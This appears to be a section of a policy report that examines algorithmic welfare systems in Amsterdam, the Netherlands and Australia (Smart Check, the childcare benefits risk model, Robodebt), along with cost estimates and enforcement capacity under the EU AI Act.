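Regulators could instead require figures at regular intervals, whether or not anyone has reported an incident. Babic and colleagues similarly suggest quarterly updates for medical AI, covering changes in the data and the device's performance. The retail chain could report selection rates for each group, as in New York's bias audits. The number of applicants would serve the same purpose as mileage does for cars.

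## Case studies of government welfare systems

Incident databases contain few harms that victims cannot see, but journalists, regulators and public inquiries sometimes obtain an agency's memos and test results, as they have for three welfare systems. Amsterdam extensively tested a model for screening welfare applications and then dropped it. The Dutch tax office used nationality in a risk model for years, and the Australian government billed hundreds of thousands of people using a calculation that its lawyers had advised against.

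### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and sends doubtful cases to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit them at home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to replace the caseworker's initial screening. This account of Smart Check relies mainly on a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, described in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

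The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors, and expected to save €2.4 million a year.

Few public bodies have assessed a system as thoroughly as the city did. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, lists a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment, an AI impact assessment and an ethics guide. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

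City staff presented the model in late 2021 to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council advised them to stop the project, arguing that analysing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council also considered it discriminatory to use age. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued.

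Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected. He warned that correcting the model for migrants as a whole could still leave subgroups such as migrant women worse off, and that this harm would be hard to detect. City councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the live pilot.

### What the bias tests found

Amsterdam first ran its welfare fraud model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. Investigators then checked whether the people it flagged needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four ways of comparing the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

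| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged, as a share of all applicants** | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants** | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation** | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged** | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality, and men were 14% more likely than women.

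The table implies that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. When groups differ like this, a model that makes mistakes cannot perform equally well for both on every such measure. The difference may be partly wrong, because deciding who needed investigating was subjective, as the city admitted.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had needed investigating, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the opposite for people whose applications had been in order. The gap in wrongful flags by nationality almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

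As a side effect, the correction widened the gap in the last row of the table. It also increased the disparity for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants. The city had not checked how the model treated parents, and journalists discovered the problem after the project had ended.

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and was barely better at finding applications that needed investigating.

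Lighthouse Reports could partly explain this. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model greatly overestimated how common such cases were. The city could have reduced the number of investigations by raising the score needed to flag an application. However, nobody has explained why the bias changed direction.

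The city itself reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrongful flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about performance is hard to reconcile with the journalists' figures, which came from the city's data. But "inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias result. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean 146 wrongly flagged women and 120 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve.

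The project team wanted another year of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city council agreed in April 2024.

### Did the checks work?

One reading is that the city's checks worked. The city set a condition, measured whether the model met it, and stopped when it could not tell. Some people probably went through a needless investigation during the pilot, but far fewer than if the city had used the model for years. The tests also showed that caseworkers in the existing process wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

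The other reading is that the city spent about €500,000 on staff time and €35,000 on Deloitte to learn what the Participation Council had told it in March 2022. Even with good intentions and every recommended safeguard, the developers could not make the model reliably fair. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, wondered whether the city could have spent the money on more personal contact with people on welfare. Ending the project also left applicants with the caseworkers, whose bias nobody had corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process".

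The first reading is persuasive about the pilot but much less so about the earlier assessments. Those assessments led to approvals, and the developers' tests on old applications suggested that they had solved the problem; only live use showed that they had not. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

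Amsterdam tried one correction on one set of old investigations, which is too little evidence for the second reading if it means that no such model could ever be fair. But the council's main objection, that checking everyone's data to find a few irregular applications is disproportionate, did not depend on the test results and would apply even to a perfectly even-handed model.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

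The Dutch tax office pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to the money. From 2013, its benefits department used a self-learning model to choose applications for manual checks. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model worked. Staff trained it on correct and incorrect applications. Each month, it scored every application by adding up points for dozens of characteristics. Caseworkers checked the applications with the highest scores but could not see what had raised them. New applicants could have to wait for their money during these checks.

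One of the characteristics was whether the applicant was Dutch. The authority accepted that residence status can affect a foreign parent's entitlement. But the model contained no information on whether someone lived in the country lawfully, so it treated every foreign applicant as a higher risk. The authority concluded that this use of nationality was unnecessary and discriminatory.

The authority could document the use of nationality in the model only from March 2016 to October 2018, although the tax office said it had begun in 2013. It ended because, when staff retrained the model, nationality no longer helped predict errors. Otherwise, foreign parents would presumably have continued to get higher scores.

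Outside supervision was slow, partly because the tax office gave the data protection authority wrong information. After a tip in April 2017, the authority asked whether officials used nationality to select people for checks, and the tax office replied that they did not. Two years later, the head of the benefits department conceded that the reply had been partly incorrect and partly incomplete. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed a €2.75 million fine on the finance minister for this unlawful use of nationality and two others. The minister had accepted the authority's findings.

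The benefits department permanently stopped using the model in July 2020 because its description of the privacy risks did not satisfy data protection law. Managers adopted the data protection impact assessment in March 2021, too late to influence a working system. The tax office had a similar problem with a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* notes that the office did not involve its internal privacy supervisor early on.

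The model was only part of the scandal, in which officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says an algorithm played "a leading role". That may be too strong, because officials used the model to select parents for checks when they first applied or reported a change, and a high score did not always lead to a check. Much of the damage came from what officials did when they found a mistake.

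Parliament investigated those decisions, though its remit did not include the risk profiles. *Ongekend onrecht* (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020) describes an "all-or-nothing" approach, under which a family could lose its entitlement for a long period over a small irregularity. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove a payment of €300 might have to repay the full €10,000. If officials also decided that the parent had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, the parent could not repay in instalments. The model therefore exposed foreign parents more often to severe penalties for minor errors.

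Several people warned the government about these rules. In 2004 its legal advisers at the Council of State recommended a hardship clause, but ministers refused because exceptions would slow down a mass process. Civil servants at the social affairs ministry warned in 2013 that full repayment was a heavy punishment for parents who had not known they were doing anything wrong. In March 2017 a legal specialist at the tax office wrote a memo advising it to compensate one group of parents. The office did not follow the advice, according to a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The memo did not reach parliament until November 2020, when *Ongekend onrecht* was still in preparation. *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021) later investigated the delay.

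Parents could object and go to court, but the administrative courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The parliamentary committee concluded that, for years, parents had not stood a chance. The government resigned in January 2021.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts automatically, without machine learning. Welfare payments depended on a recipient's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held mostly annual figures. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared those figures with the income recipients had reported. Recipients were asked to explain any difference, which often meant finding payslips several years old. If they could not explain it, the system spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt. Previously, officials had more often asked employers for the details.

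A hypothetical case shows how averaging annual income can produce a false debt. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives benefits. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year and stops claiming. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have had A$1,000 of undeclared income in each fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the system calculates a debt of A$425 for each of those fortnights, or A$5,525 in total, although she owes nothing.

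The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that in late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the law, which required actual fortnightly income. A briefing in February 2015 told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the scheme might need new legislation. Although the lawyers had not changed their advice, the proposal that later went to cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging.

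Holmes found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. Morrison rejects this finding. The scheme was expected to save more than A$1 billion, which gave ministers and officials little reason to reconsider whether it needed legislation.

Warnings continued after the scheme began. By early 2017 large numbers of recipients were complaining publicly, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, opened an inquiry. His report criticised the way the department treated people but did not settle whether averaging was lawful. Holmes found that the two departments had misled the Ombudsman's office.

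People could also appeal to a tribunal. In March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled that an averaged debt had no legal basis, and he ruled the same way in later cases. The government did not appeal, so no higher court considered the point, and the tribunal did not publish such decisions. The people who had appealed no longer owed the money, but the department kept sending the same kind of bill to others.

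The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato. In 2021 the court approved a settlement for more than 400,000 people, worth about A$1.8 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and compensation. Holmes called the scheme "crude and cruel". It cost the government more than it saved.

### Who could stop the project?

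| | Smart Check | Dutch childcare model | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Was there an assessment?** | Several before the pilot, with bias tests and consultation | Managers adopted one after they had stopped the model | Lawyers advised before launch that averaging was unlawful |
| **Could it stop the project?** | Only if the alderman acted on it, which he did after the pilot | No, it came too late | Only if officials and ministers acted on it, which they did not |
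| **Did monitoring detect harm?** | Yes, within months, though it missed the effect on parents | The department's own did not; a tip led the regulator to it | Complaints and tribunal rulings revealed it, but the scheme continued |
| **Could people complain?** | Yes, about a refusal, but probably not about being flagged | Yes, but courts upheld full repayment until 2019 | Yes, but a successful appeal helped only one person |

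The Australian lawyers gave clearer advice than any of Amsterdam's assessors. Their question had a definite answer, and they answered it correctly before the scheme had harmed anyone. More thorough analysis would not have helped, because the people who wanted the scheme controlled what cabinet was told.

The same weakness exists wherever the organisation that writes an assessment also decides what to do with it, as with the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment. Holmes recommended that ministers taking a proposal to cabinet attach legal advice on whether it needs legislation. Ministers would then find it harder to overlook lawyers' objections, though lawyers would not have a veto. She also recommended considering a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions.

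Amsterdam's alderman had the power to stop Smart Check and reasons to use it. He told the council that other parties would rightly have criticised him for presenting a pilot with an enormously biased algorithm. The childcare scandal had brought down the national government less than three years earlier, so continuing was politically dangerous. A city without that recent history might have accepted the same test results and given the team its extra year. The project was also still small, whereas the Australian government had already counted on the savings from Robodebt.

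Knowing beforehand which result would end the project probably helped everyone involved in Amsterdam. The developers expected the city to cancel it if they could not correct the bias. Neither the Dutch tax office nor the Australian departments seem to have set such a condition. An agency could publish one before a pilot starts and name the official who will decide. It could also be required to reply in writing to any group of affected people that advises it to stop. Amsterdam's council, one such group, got changes to the model, but its central objection had no formal effect.

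Someone needs to look for patterns in complaints. Each Australian who won at the tribunal had exposed a fault in the whole scheme, yet the department could treat every ruling as a single case. A government could require an agency that repeatedly loses on the same legal point to appeal or suspend the practice. This would not have helped Dutch parents, because the courts there ruled wrongly for years, and it would do little for people who never learn that a model flagged them.

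### Why these cases are known

None of these cases is typical. The two scandals became known because they harmed so many people that courts, journalists and parliaments eventually investigated. A faulty system that harmed 200 people might never attract an inquiry, and neither would one that worked well.

When Lighthouse Reports requested Amsterdam's documents, the city supplied them immediately, whereas other agencies had resisted for over a year. The journalists concluded that Amsterdam was forthcoming because it had taken such care. Rotterdam told them it had never run the code designed to test its fraud model for bias against vulnerable groups, and the French family benefits agency had never audited its model for bias. Well-documented pilots therefore come disproportionately from agencies that expect the documents to reflect well on them.

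Projects that an assessment stops early are probably the hardest to find. If a manager drops an idea soon after a lawyer objects, there is no system to investigate and often no published document. Case studies may therefore make assessments look less effective than they are. They also cannot show how often officials heed a warning, because they cover only a few places where someone later obtained the files.

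Researchers could get closer to an answer by drawing a random sample from a public register, such as Canada's list of 409 systems, and asking each agency who objected and what changed as a result. They would also need the agencies' lists of abandoned projects, because registers of working systems leave those projects out.

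## Surveys and estimates of readiness and cost

Surveys and cost estimates cover many more organisations than case studies do, but in less detail, and they depend on what people report about themselves or expect to happen. Nobody has measured what the AI Act's high-risk duties cost, because the duties do not apply yet. Most of the figures that politicians and lobbyists quote come from one study, written before the Act's text was final.

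### Where the cost figures come from

The European Commission commissioned *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) from the think tank CEPS and two consultancies to support its proposal for the Act. The study split each requirement into tasks and estimated how long each task would take. For a system that costs €170,000 to develop, it estimated 343 hours of work a year, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Adding €500 for data, €5,000 for security testing and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time brought the total to €29,277, or 17% of the development cost.

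Some of these inputs are weak. The €170,000 figure comes from the websites of software and marketing firms. Most experts at the researchers' workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, and doubling that rate would raise the total to about €40,000. The estimate for human oversight covers a tenth of a data scientist's time, €500 of software and 27 hours of other work. It would not cover the 50 hours a retail chain's recruiters would need every quarter to read 1,000 rejected applications at three minutes each.

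Renda and colleagues predicted that the average cost would be lower, at about €18,600 by 2025, because companies already do some of this work. They based the reduction on how much data each sector uses and assumed that no company could avoid more than half the cost.

The largest figures are for quality management systems and come from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips. He estimated that a company with 100 employees launching one medical device would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality system if it had none, and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Six of the 11 workshop participants who answered a short survey found his estimates the most realistic.

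The Commission published much lower figures in 2021. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives them as at most about €10,000 for a company that follows normal business practice, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. These figures exclude the cost of a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI already had one. That is plausible for a manufacturer of medical scanners, but less so for a ten-person company that sells recruitment software.

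A newer range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system circulates as a Commission estimate for systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) quotes it without naming a source document. The range matches neither the Commission's 2021 figures nor the study's totals, so it is safer not to use it until someone shows how it was calculated.

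### How €29,277 became €31 billion

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, said the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years (Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*). That figure matches 17% of €182 billion, the total of Renda and colleagues' higher forecasts of AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025.

CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that this calculation treats every AI system as high-risk and assumes that companies do none of the required work already. Renda and colleagues assumed that 10% of systems would be high-risk. With that share, and after deducting work that companies do anyway, their forecasts give a cost of €2.4 billion over the five years. The total would be €4.4 billion if every high-risk system also needed an outside assessment.

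Mueller also put the cost for a typical small or medium-sized company at up to €400,000. An EU official told Tech Monitor that this was false, and CEPS suspected that the think tank had added together two figures from the CEPS study. But that study gives €401,450 as the most that a company with 100 employees and no quality system would pay in its first year. Mueller's mistake was to present this maximum as a typical company's cost.

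For a company with 50 employees, the top of the range is €319,000. In *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB*, Wondrasek (2026) found the same number in a statement by the European Round Table for Industry, a lobby group for large companies. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that an average smaller company, with a turnover of €10 million and a 10% profit margin, would lose 40% of its profits. That implies a cost of €400,000, most of which the company would pay only once.

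### What a fixed cost does to a small provider

These totals include fees for outside assessors, which the provider of the job-application ranking system would not pay because it does its own assessment. Renda and colleagues treated half of most set-up costs as fixed and scaled the other half with the number of employees. The figures in the table use their method for a company without a quality system, but leave out the assessors' fees.

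| | 10 employees | 100 employees |
|---|---|---|
| **Set-up, training and documentation** | €68,000–123,000 | €125,000–225,000 |
| **One person to run the system, per year** | €62,400 | €62,400 |
| **Total in the first year** | €130,000–185,000 | €187,000–287,000 |
| **Total per employee** | €13,000–18,500 | €1,900–2,900 |

If the ten-person company had a turnover of €1.5 million, it would spend about a tenth of that on compliance in the first year. The researchers' method covers only companies with up to 100 employees, but a large provider with a turnover of €500 million could spend ten times as much as the small company and still use only 0.3% of its turnover. The large provider could also use the same quality system for many products.

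The small company's real cost would probably be lower, because the estimate includes a full-time compliance employee, a tenth of its workforce, whereas the amended Act allows it a simplified quality system. However, Renda and colleagues left out legal fees and the sales a company loses while it waits to launch. Leaving out legal fees affects small companies most, because they more often need outside lawyers.

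### The estimates behind the postponement

When the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, it acknowledged that there were "no reliable calculations" of compliance costs. It had received 44 responses to a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary commitment to prepare for the Act early. One question asked how much more compliance would cost without harmonised standards. Of the companies that answered it, 20% expected an increase of at least 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The others gave no figure. The exact percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so probably only 15 or 30 companies answered the question.

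The European Commission estimated an average increase of 34% from these answers. Averaging the midpoints of the ranges gives exactly this figure if the 40% who gave no number are counted as expecting no increase. Without them, the average would be 57%. The Commission then applied the 34% to its 2021 forecast of total costs and concluded that the delay would save companies €68–204 million a year.

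The largest saving, €223 million a year, came from abolishing the general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. The Commission assumed that this duty cost each of 222,750 companies €1,000. The legislators weakened the duty but kept it, so the saving should be smaller.

*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (Jacques Delors Centre, 2026) criticises the Commission for counting the savings from weaker rules but not the costs they might cause. The clearest example is the rejected proposal to stop registering exempt systems, which would have saved €100 per company and at most €148,500 a year across the EU. Authorities could easily have spent more than that looking for unregistered systems.

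### Do companies know which rules apply to them?

In 2023 the appliedAI Institute reviewed 106 AI systems used in companies against the draft Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share could have been from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission expected 5–15%. The systems were not a random sample, but uncertainty about the high-risk share affects every estimate of total cost. If 20% of systems were high-risk instead of 10%, Renda and colleagues' totals would double.

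The Act's final text left companies uncertain about what it requires. In the Commission's 2025 panel of small and medium-sized companies, 30% named uncertainty about the Act's scope and applicable rules as a difficulty, the most common answer. Among the AI Pact signatories, 75% complained of ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance. The signatories had volunteered to prepare, and nearly half had more than 750 employees, so ordinary companies may well be less sure.

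All of these surveys predate the draft classification guidelines of May 2026. A repeat of the 2023 review would show whether the guidelines help.

### How many hospitals test their models?

Surveys can also measure what organisations already do. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system (about 40% of all hospitals), and 44% had tested for bias (about 29% of all hospitals).

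Most hospitals with models got them from the company that supplied their patient-record software, as the University of Michigan did with the Epic sepsis model. Hospitals with high operating margins, and those that had developed their own models, were more likely to report testing models locally. Patients at poorer hospitals may therefore be less protected, even if the software is identical.

The answers do not show how good the tests were. A hospital that checked one model on 200 patients and a hospital that checked every model each quarter could both answer yes. The person who fills in the survey may also not know what each department does, or may give the answer that sounds responsible. A researcher could ask a random sample of the hospitals for their latest test results.

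### How many people will supervise the rules?

The delay in naming national authorities also affects the number of people available to enforce the Act. In the 2025 working document, the Commission estimated that the EU would need at least 117 people to supervise systems built on general-purpose models if each country did the work itself. This assumes one technical expert in most countries and a team of ten in each of the other ten. The Commission preferred to centralise the work and asked for 50 enforcement posts at the AI Office, plus three to run a test environment where companies can try out systems under supervision.

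Those 50 people would oversee at least 230 systems, up to 100 more on large platforms, and hundreds of smaller systems. Even without the smaller ones, that is six or seven systems each. Fifty people may be enough to answer complaints and inspect a few systems thoroughly, but they seem too few to test every system regularly, given how often providers update their software.

These are planning figures and do not show how many experts the authorities have hired. Member states told the Commission that they lacked money and staff, partly because they compete with private companies for people who understand AI. Those that want the EU to take over some of the work have a reason to emphasise these shortages, but the missed deadlines suggest that the shortages are real.

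### Are the duties too heavy?

Critics argue that the duties will discourage useful products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the Omnibus only delayed them. EAIF (2025), which represents AI start-ups, complained more narrowly that even if standards arrived in early 2026, companies would have only a few months to apply them. The postponement largely resolves EAIF's complaint, but not Raposo's.

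The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* argues that makers of machines, medical devices and radio equipment already follow the world's strictest safety rules, and that there have been "no red flags" in these sectors. Its concern about duplicate paperwork is reasonable, and the Omnibus partly addressed it. The claim of "no red flags" is hard to accept for medical devices, since manufacturers in the US had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices by late 2024.

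Supporters of the duties consider the costs modest. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put them at 0.07% to 1.34% of investment, but this estimate covers developers of very large general-purpose models, whose budgets are enormous, so it is of little use in judging the costs for a ten-person company that sells hiring software. A better argument is that other businesses already accept much closer supervision. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that a sandwich chain faces unannounced hygiene inspections but no equivalent checks on the AI that screens its job applicants.

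Based on the available figures, the duties look affordable for large providers and companies that already have a quality system, but they could be a serious burden for a small company that starts from nothing. Some companies told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid regulated AI to save money, but the researchers did not count how many would or assess how useful the abandoned products would have been.

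The cost studies also leave out most of the benefit, and none of them estimates how much the duties reduce the risk. With a full-time compliance employee, the ten-person company would spend roughly €400,000 on its quality system over five years. In the earlier example, one error in a ranking system cost applicants €800,000. If such an error were otherwise certain to happen during those five years, the benefit would match the cost if the duties made it half as likely. If the error had only a one-in-five chance, even preventing it entirely would not justify the cost, unless the company had many more customers or the duties also prevented other harm.

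Each side also has reasons to prefer certain numbers. ITIF, with which the Center for Data Innovation is affiliated, receives money from large technology companies. The Future Society used its low estimate to recommend stricter rules. The Commission benefited from low cost estimates in 2021, when it proposed the Act, and from high savings estimates in 2025, when it proposed relaxing it. The Commission's calculations can still be right, and it published enough of them for others to find the weak assumptions. After December 2027, regulators could ask a random sample of providers, including those that decided to leave the market, for their actual hours and invoices.
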